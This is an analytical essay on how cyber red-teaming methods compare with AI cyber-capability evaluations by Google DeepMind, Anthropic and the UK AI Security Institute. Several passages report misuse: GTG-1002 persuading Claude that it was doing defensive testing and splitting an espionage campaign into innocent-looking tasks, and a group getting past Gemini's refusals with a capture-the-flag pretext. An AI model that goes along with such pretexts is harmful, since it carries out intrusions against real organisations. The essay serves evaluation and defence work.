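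Suppose the firm is a bank that settles payments for smaller banks, and the intelligence provider finds that a criminal group has been phoning help desks in the industry to get passwords reset. In one scenario, the testers might imitate that group, try to reach the payment system and show they could have sent a fraudulent payment. They start by calling the help desk. If it refuses, they might send a forged email or look for a way in through a supplier. The bank's security team does not know this is a test. If it spots the intruders and locks an account, the testers have to work around that, as the criminals would.

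If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working employee account, so that they don't spend all twelve weeks trying to get in. After the attack, the testers and the security team go through it together to see what the defenders missed.

The 2025 regulation lets the firm base one of the scenarios on a forward-looking threat, which can be fictional. This gives testers some room to try methods that no attacker has used yet, which the ATT&CK catalogue mostly leaves out.

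Supervisors publish few details, because a report on how to break into a named bank would help criminals, but the Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of CBEST findings. These summaries repeatedly describe ordinary weaknesses, including poor passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured or unpatched systems and inadequate monitoring. The findings are useful to the firms, but the tests may reveal little about new attack methods, because a tester who can get in with a badly stored password has no reason to try anything more sophisticated.

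Similar exercises outside finance show how much the defenders matter. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) covers two tests by the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its red teams gained extensive control of both organisations' networks, but only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, a difference that a test without defenders would not have shown.

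### Freshness, realism, cost and comparability

Bank testers work from more recent information than MITRE's script contains. The intelligence provider gathers it for each test and remains available during the attack, so the testers can use something discovered a few weeks earlier. But MITRE tests products every year, while a bank may go three years between tests, so the bank's latest result may be more out of date.

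The bank tests are also more realistic, since they involve real systems and real employees who don't know about the test. But testers can't threaten an employee's family or crash the payment system to cover their tracks, and a state intelligence service can wait much longer than twelve weeks.

That realism takes a lot of work. Clancy says 12 to 15 people at MITRE work on the evaluations, and they can reuse one script for every vendor. A bank needs its own intelligence, scenarios and testers. Five testers working for the minimum twelve weeks would amount to 60 person-weeks, not counting the intelligence provider, the control team or the repairs.

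The bank tests do worst on comparability, because two banks will have different scenarios, testers and leg-ups. If the testers reach the payment system at one bank but not the other, the second bank may have better defences, or it may have hired worse testers. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking banks, though they are good for finding faults to fix.

### Should AI red teaming copy cyber red teaming?

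*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should be seen as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Cyber red teams already know how to imitate realistic attackers, agree on rules of engagement and build tools for repeatable exercises, but they would need to learn that AI systems fail in new ways and that some of their flaws can't be patched. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also draws on cybersecurity. It argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the wider systems and the people who use them.

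The advice is sound for tests of an AI product's safeguards, because the developer, like a bank, has defences that testers try to get around. The developer could commission intelligence on who is likely to misuse the product and let the testers change tactics when a filter blocks them.

Sinha and colleagues want both realism and repeatability, but these have mostly come from different kinds of cyber test. MITRE makes its product tests repeatable by fixing the attacker's steps, while the bank tests are realistic because the attackers choose their own. Red teams that borrow from cyber red teaming still have to decide which to prefer.

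The analogy is weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the model being tested is the attacker or the attacker's assistant. A bank that does badly can fix its passwords and become safer, but a developer whose model turns out to be good at hacking has to restrict access or add safeguards, which usually leave the skill in place. A vendor that wants to look good in MITRE's test makes its product more sensitive, whereas a developer that wants its model to look safe can put less effort into elicitation. Anyone enforcing rules against tuning would therefore have to check whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

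Using a model as the attacker makes the trade-off easier. Evaluators can let the model improvise and still get comparable success rates, because they can reset a simulated network and run the test a hundred times from the same starting point. A bank can't do that with human testers, because its staff would learn from the first attempt. AI evaluators tend to script the attacker's surroundings instead, although the UK's AISI has built a hardened network with no planted attack path. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models still broke into it.

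The leg-up is probably the easiest practice to borrow. If a model fails to steal a password at the third step of a cyber range, evaluators could record the failure, give it the password and let it continue. Otherwise, one failure could hide the model's ability to complete all the later steps, and a real attacker might just buy the password. The forward-looking scenario is also worth borrowing, for attacks that are impractical without a capable model.

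## Google DeepMind's tests built from records of real attacks

MITRE's product tests copy one or two known groups at a time. In March 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described tests for AI models that draw on a much broader record, including thousands of attempts by attackers to use AI. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, wanted to know how much time and money a model would save an attacker. A score on hacking puzzles doesn't measure that, because the puzzles may have little to do with the parts of a real attack that take the most time and money.

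### Choosing the attacks

The team analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including activity on Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Many of the paper's examples are minor, such as researching a published software flaw or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. The team also used a public database of major incidents and the files of Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients.

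From these sources they picked attack types that are common, do serious damage and would probably benefit from AI. They settled on seven:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about
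- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

The categories overlap, since a phishing email often delivers malware, which may use a zero-day flaw. Rodriguez and colleagues treat each category as a chain of up to seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

### Finding the expensive stages

Next, the team looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers. They listed candidates from Mandiant's files, then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed for 13 major attacks. These included Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the 2020 SolarWinds spying campaign.

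Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and other expenses a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
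|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious code | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

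These figures are rough. Only one expert priced each of six attacks, although a second commented on the estimate. The averages also depend heavily on which attacks are included. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

The team chose 50 hacking challenges that test the bottleneck skills. The challenges came from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some involved finding and exploiting a flaw, and others involved avoiding detection or attacking a small simulated network.

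In results that are now out of date, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, with 30 commands allowed for each. It solved both of the trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or got stuck trying small variations on an idea that wasn't working.

The breakdown by skill is less dated. The model succeeded at 40% of tasks on hiding from defenders, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI would mostly make attackers faster and let them attack more targets. They also argued that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected gathering information, hiding from defenders and keeping access to a network after breaking in.

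The evidence on reconnaissance is mixed. Attackers were already using AI for it, and it was expensive according to the survey, but Gemini was bad at it. Gemini did fairly well at evasion, but the paper places evasion mainly in installation and command and control, which together make up only about a tenth of an attack's cost. Eliminating the cost of both stages would therefore save an attacker little directly. Cost probably understates the value of stealth, though, because an intruder who gets caught loses everything spent on the earlier stages.

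The last step of the framework is a "cost differential score", which would show how much a model cuts the cost of an attack. It would account for how long the model needs, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The paper gives success rates and a heat map of potential savings for six of the seven attack types, but no such score for Gemini.

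Success rates are a poor measure of how much labour a model saves an attacker. A model that succeeds at 40% of evasion tasks can save nearly all the labour of evasion if failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, because the attacker can keep trying until one works. If one failure alerts the victim, the same model may save nothing.

### How an old basket hides a saving

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, weighting each item by how much households spend on it. If people switch from renting DVDs to paying for streaming, the office has to revise the basket. The DeepMind basket contains attacks, with each method weighted by how common it is, and the team wants it to change over time too.

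Suppose, for example, that the basket contains only one attack, in which a criminal researches a company, writes malware and sends it in a forged email. The criminal could instead befriend the volunteer who maintains a piece of software the company uses and hide the malware in an update, which is an attack the basket doesn't include.

| Stage (invented figures) | In the basket? | Cost without the model | Cost with the model |
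|---|---|---|---|
| Research the company | Yes | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Write the malware | Yes | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Send a forged email | Yes | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Befriend the maintainer and poison an update | No | $60,000 | $6,000 |

Without the model, the email attack costs $100,000 and the poisoned update costs $130,000. Criminals choose the email, so the evaluators are right to leave the other attack out. With the model, the email attack costs $90,000 and the poisoned update costs $66,000. The basket's cost falls by 10%, but the cheapest way into the company is now 34% cheaper. The evaluators priced everything in the basket correctly but missed most of the change because the stage that became much cheaper had no weight.

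Incident records will eventually show criminals switching to poisoned updates, but only after some of the attacks have happened. When DeepMind revises its tests, it could keep the results comparable by running the old and new tests on the same model. Statistics offices do something similar when they revise a basket of goods, pricing the old and new baskets over the same period and linking the two series.

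### What attackers did next

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which supplied the misuse records, published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in November 2025. The report describes the first malware the group had seen query an AI model while running. Russian state hackers used one such program against Ukraine. It prompted an open-weight model to write the commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. Such programs still belong under malware in the 2025 basket, but a test that asks a model to write a malicious program once wouldn't cover this use of a model.

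The same report describes a group, probably Chinese, that used Gemini to find its way around unfamiliar cloud systems. Earlier hackers might have needed to recruit a specialist for that. None of the seven attack types is specific to the cloud, so the tests would measure this advantage only if they happened to include cloud targets.

The next edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups in late 2025, and only early interest in building AI agents. Anthropic had already disclosed the spying campaign in which Claude Code did most of the work. Google's records cover only part of what attackers do, so a basket that relied on them would have been late to include AI agents.

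The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular server administration tool. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, but the code showed signs of coming from an AI model, including textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

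The basket already included zero-day attacks, and the 2025 paper had predicted that AI would help find new flaws and write exploits for them. But this flaw was a logical mistake in the login rules, where a developer had written in an exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers AI models good at spotting such mistakes and conventional scanners likely to miss them. The paper's list of representative exploitation methods includes SQL injection, memory flaws and weak random numbers, but not logical mistakes of this kind. A basket can have the right categories but outdated tasks within them.

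Poisoned software is a clearer omission. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP inserted password-stealing code into widely used open-source projects, including one that connects other software to AI models. The malware category covers part of such an attack, but none of the seven categories is about compromising a supplier the victim trusts. The SolarWinds hackers did that, so the team had estimated the cost of such an attack without giving the method its own category.

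TeamPCP also used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass password-stealing campaign in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). By November, Google was reporting on attackers who use several agents at once. According to Kidwai's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026), a planning agent assigns tasks to other agents, which search for exposed files, probe login pages and switch to a new internet address if a security system blocks them.

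The cost survey would probably miss some of the savings from agents like these. The experts priced each stage separately, so the survey leaves out the cost of deciding what to do next and carrying results from one stage to another. A model that is mediocre at every stage could still save an attacker a lot of money by running all of them without supervision.

The November report also complicates the paper's argument about evasion. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the hackers' tools sacrificed stealth for speed and succeeded despite leaving plenty of traces. Attackers who can finish before anyone responds may have less need to hide, so evasion might deserve more weight in assessing long-term espionage than fast criminal attacks.

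Kidwai reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day flaws in August 2026, up from about eight a month a year earlier. If weights depend on how common a method is, zero-day attacks should now count for more, whatever part AI played in the increase.

### Has DeepMind updated the basket?

Rodriguez and colleagues promised to continuously update the attack chains, the bottleneck analysis and the tests. DeepMind is well placed to do so because it doesn't have to wait for Google's threat reports. In early June 2025, the group that writes those reports found an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite itself. The group published its findings five months later, after DeepMind had already used them to strengthen the model and its filters.

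The threat reports are more specific about safeguards than about capability tests. One Chinese group got around Gemini's refusals by pretending to be in a capture-the-flag competition, and DeepMind used what Google learned to make the model better at refusing. In its February and May reports, Google says DeepMind creates new evaluation techniques in response to misuse, but doesn't mention any change to the seven attack types or their weights.

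DeepMind could show whether its cyber tests are up to date by publishing the attack types and weights behind each model's tests and the date of the newest incident records it used. Better scores for newer Gemini models wouldn't show this, since a model can improve on an old set of tests.

### Does past misuse only show what old models could do?

Attackers in 2024 mostly asked models for help that the models of the time could give. A test based on those requests could measure help with phishing emails well but be a poor measure of whether a model can run a whole intrusion. More records wouldn't fix this, because 12,000 attempts with weak models are poor evidence of what attackers would try with a strong one.

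According to the paper, the basket should reflect "current and anticipated methodologies". The cost survey supports this better than the misuse records do, because the experts estimated costs without AI. If a stage is expensive for people, evaluators have a reason to test it even if no attacker has yet used a model for it. Finding zero-day flaws is an example, and the paper was right to include it.

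But the paper illustrates all seven attack types with past incidents, the oldest from 2008. It mostly predicts that AI will improve attacks people already carry out. An attack that was always too expensive for people to carry out would be missing from the misuse records and the survey, as it would be from ATT&CK.

DeepMind could look for such attacks by asking its experts what they would try if the most expensive stage cost almost nothing. In the invented example, someone would probably have suggested the poisoned update. The evaluators could then start testing it before any criminal had used it. They would have to guess how much weight to give it, but could replace the guess once they had records of real incidents.

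## What Anthropic's banned accounts show about attackers' methods

Google's misuse records helped DeepMind decide which attacks to test. In Anthropic's published analysis of its own misuse records, the most dangerous attacker used about as many methods as dozens of less dangerous ones, which exposes a weakness in any test built from a list of attack methods.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study leaves out other accounts banned for the same reason in that period because they lacked enough detail to identify the attacker's methods.

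### From an account to a risk score

Anthropic summarised what each account had done, identified the methods and matched them to v18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The largest category, Defense Evasion, appeared in 84.4% of accounts. MITRE had split that tactic in two 36 days before the study came out, so it was no longer in the current version of ATT&CK.

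Each account also got a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clearly the person intends harm, how skilled they seem, what other intelligence exists about them and how they avoid detection. Claude grades their skill from their prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and the programming interface score highest because they can automate actions.
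- Impact, worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's investigators and its classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful use.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack won't succeed without all three. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to identify accounts that need attention, including those that haven't caused harm yet. Suppose an attacker gets Claude to write working malware, and the account scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact because Anthropic finds no victim. Adding the scores gives 60, whereas multiplying them would give 0 and make the account look harmless until someone used the malware.

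Their other example is a novice with no malicious intent who plays around with a coding agent and accidentally gets it to produce an exploit that can spread by itself.

Because the score is a sum, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also hides differences between attackers, since a skilled attacker with no known victims could get the same score of 60 as a clumsy one with many.

### What attackers used Claude for

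Most attackers wanted help with preparation, especially writing malware and making it harder to detect.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

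Lateral movement means getting from one machine to another inside a network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, but they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique predicted a high score nearly as well.

Part of this link probably comes from how the score is calculated. Someone moving around inside a company's network usually has a victim, which adds impact points that a malware author with no known victim may not get.

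The finding still matters for choosing tests. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of the observations, so if evaluators chose 1,000 tasks in proportion to how often attackers used each technique, only about seven would test it. Attacks on cloud infrastructure would also get little weight, even though the highest-scoring campaign in the data moved through a victim's cloud systems.

The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with their risk score (0.27), accounting for roughly 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. Technical skill had about the same correlation with the rest of the score (0.28). The choice of interface made no measurable difference, but 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which left relatively few for comparison.

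The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The median number of techniques did not change, but attackers moved somewhat towards work inside networks. Looking up a victim's user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

### The campaign that scored 100

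In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that used Claude Code, run by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Several low-risk accounts used more techniques.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. A human operator chose a target. The group's software then split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked innocent by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. The operators had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

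Claude chose each step based on what it had found in the previous one. It mapped a target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers already use. The group focused its own engineering on connecting them to Claude and tracking the attack across sessions.

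Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, then the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also decided when Claude could use stolen passwords and which data to take.

Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

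MITRE's ATT&CK entry for the campaign is incomplete. As of August 2026, it listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques, four fewer than Anthropic counted. It omits three that Guru and colleagues single out as signs of hands-on work inside a network: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and packaging stolen data. Anthropic named these techniques in June, after MITRE had published the entry.

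### Why testing each technique is not enough

Guru and colleagues found an ATT&CK category for each of their observations. But ATT&CK v18 had no entry for an agent that runs an attack by itself or decides where to go next, the features that distinguished GTG-1002. The closest entry on MITRE's page for the campaign is "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", which records only that the group had access to Claude Code.

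Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new AI techniques in v20, but those are attacks on AI systems. The preparation and execution techniques it lists still include none for using an agent to run a whole break-in.

A developer could therefore test every technique in the catalogue and still underestimate a model's ability to carry out an attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has a 70% chance of completing each step on any one try. If it gets only one try per step, it completes the attack about 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). If it detects its failures and can try each step up to three times, it completes each step about 97% of the time and the whole attack about 76% of the time. Testing the steps separately, with one try each, would give 70% in both cases. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and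 that failures don't alert the victim, but it shows how much the ability to recover can matter.

Cyber ranges are better suited to measuring orchestration because the model has to carry out a whole attack. Evaluators could make them more like GTG-1002's campaign by adding a human operator. A model working alone may invent a password and waste the rest of its token budget trying to use it. An operator who checks the model's work for ten minutes could spot the mistake and redirect the model. Running the range with and without the operator would show how much a little supervision improves the model's performance.

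GTG-1002 hid the purpose of its attack by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, so a safeguard test that submits one harmful request at a time would not show whether a developer's filters can stop this method.

Anthropic has updated its classifiers in response to the findings. It is also developing ways to detect agentic misuse that doesn't fit ATT&CK, and is talking to MITRE about extending the catalogue. Guru and colleagues don't describe a new capability test modelled on the campaign, although Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before wide release.

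### The limits of one company's records

Anthropic can only see what people do with Claude, and some attackers use several companies' models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* investigates an intrusion that began in January 2026 at a Mexican water utility. The attackers used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the collected data and write it up in Spanish, so neither company's records would cover the whole operation.

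Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found attackers in Latin America running their own copies of NextChat, a chat interface that can connect to different companies' models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers may leave no record with any AI company. State hackers have the money and the motive to do that, so Anthropic's data probably underrepresents them.

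The study also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests at its peak, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that some Chinese hackers now use AI slowly and quietly to avoid detection. An account that makes a few careful requests a day is harder to notice, and even if Anthropic bans it, it may leave too little evidence for the study to include.

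The bans may help explain why so few accounts used Claude for lateral movement. If Anthropic bans someone who is still writing malware, the record ends before they could move through a victim's network. Other attackers may have done the later stages by hand or with another model. The 6.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attackers who would use AI for lateral movement if nobody stopped them.

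Another problem is that Anthropic assigns the scores itself, with Claude grading the attackers' skill. When Guru and colleagues removed those grades, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that Claude's grades have little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't test the other parts of the score, which also depend on Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

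The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed, but point out that more attackers were asking for help inside networks. But better detection of that work would produce the same pattern. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 around the start of the second six months, then expanded its detection and improved its cyber classifiers. Classifier scores also feed into the impact score, so these changes could have raised scores as well as the number of risky accounts caught.

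The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from 0.50 to 1.28. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. This is possible, since Anthropic had just built tools for the purpose, but it would be a big improvement, so some of the rise is probably real. Anthropic could check by applying the same detection and scoring to both halves of the year, if it still has the older logs.

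Outside evidence supports the study's account of how attackers use AI better than it supports the reported rise in risky accounts. Dragos found that the water utility's attackers used well-documented techniques, and that the difference was how quickly AI applied them. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern in research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. Neither source addresses whether the share of risky accounts on Claude rose by two thirds.

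### How GTG-1002's approach spread

When the study came out in June 2026, its data was two to fifteen months old. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report, while people chose the targets and reviewed what to steal.

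These cases show what a simulated attacker should now be able to do, but not how common such attacks are, because Anthropic picked them for being notable or new. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrite the malware until it got through. A range with a fixed defence would only partly test this ability. Evaluators could update the defence to recognise the model's first attempt, then see whether the model finds another way through.

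The cases also show how few resources an attacker needs. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from Anthropic's paying customers. In another case, criminals used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Its records, like Google's, therefore mostly show what attackers do with less capable models.

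Evaluators testing the strongest models can at least give them software as good as the attackers'. GTG-1002 had to build its own, but free programs such as PentAGI now do much of the same work. Evaluators who use weaker software are testing for a less capable attacker than anyone could become by downloading one of these programs.

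## The UK AI Security Institute's replacement of tests that models have mastered

Good attack software is of no use if the test is already too easy. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has twice moved to a harder kind of test, first from chat questions to capture-the-flag tasks and then to cyber ranges. In April 2026 a model became the first to finish one of AISI's two ranges. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished both.

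### From chat questions to whole networks

In 2023, AISI tested models by probing them in a chat. This suited models that could only write text, since they could help an attacker only by explaining things. But turning an explanation of a flaw into a working attack takes much more work, and a chat can't show whether the model could do that work by itself. This limitation mattered more once developers gave models tools and let them act over many steps.

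In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to do the hacking. AISI's suite has 96 of these tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a subset of 70 that it uses to compare new models with old ones, much as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend. Of the 70, 18 need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten.

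Models moved up these levels quickly. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 73% of expert tasks over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

The tasks had other faults besides getting easier for models. AISI began by adapting public challenges, which *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes as unrealistic, too simple and bad at representing defenders' monitoring. These challenges also test skills one at a time, while a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

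### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to scout the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. It gets Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and a simple scaffold that lets it run a command, look at the result and decide what to do next.

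AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, although *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its research paper on the ranges, put the figure at 14. Counting completed steps can make a model look closer to finishing than it is, because some steps take much longer than others. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%).

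"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The most recent models in the paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

AISI then gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens each, and it succeeded in three. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", but AISI found that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Helping the model past those sections, as security testers at banks are helped when they get stuck, would have let AISI test the industrial part too.

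The table shows results on "The Last Ones" with the same token budget.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

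Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. The "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that capabilities can jump without a new model release. A test result for one checkpoint may therefore not hold for a later one with the same name.

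In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it was about to become open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 carried out one complete attack in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had averaged 11 steps.

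Four publicly released closed models had also finished the range by August, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Evaluators could still use the range to distinguish Kimi K3 from those models, but had little room left to distinguish those models from one another.

### Why the doubling time kept changing

AISI uses its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate models' time horizons. It measures a task's length by how long the task would take an expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to similar tasks and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, so it understates what models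 can do with a larger budget.

AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

AISI treats the change as an acceleration, and newer models were improving faster than the old trend. But the two estimates also seem to cover different periods. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, and AISI called its 8-month estimate an upper bound. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out the earlier, slower years would shorten the estimated doubling time even without any new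 models.

How AISI measured task length may also have mattered, since the chart used only experts' estimates. Using an 80% success rate does not explain the difference, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software results of METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models.

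Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its tasks were too short. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

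If a model completes every task, its success rate never drops to 80%, the point used to calculate its time horizon. Its results on these tasks would look the same whether its time horizon was 15 hours or 100. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. The cap keeps models comparable, but the comparison now depends on limiting their performance.

Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks in April but solved all the longest tasks in May. The newer checkpoint may explain some of the difference. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly. AISI's suite may still contain tasks that are hard for the best models, even though it has no unsolved long tasks left.

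### What a network without defenders leaves out

"The Last Ones" has no security staff watching the network and no software to detect an intruder, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The model starts inside the network, and AISI built in a path to the data. AISI therefore concludes from Mythos Preview's success only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access.

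The American government's red teams found such targets, and Google has reported criminals who give up stealth for speed. A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for attackers like these.

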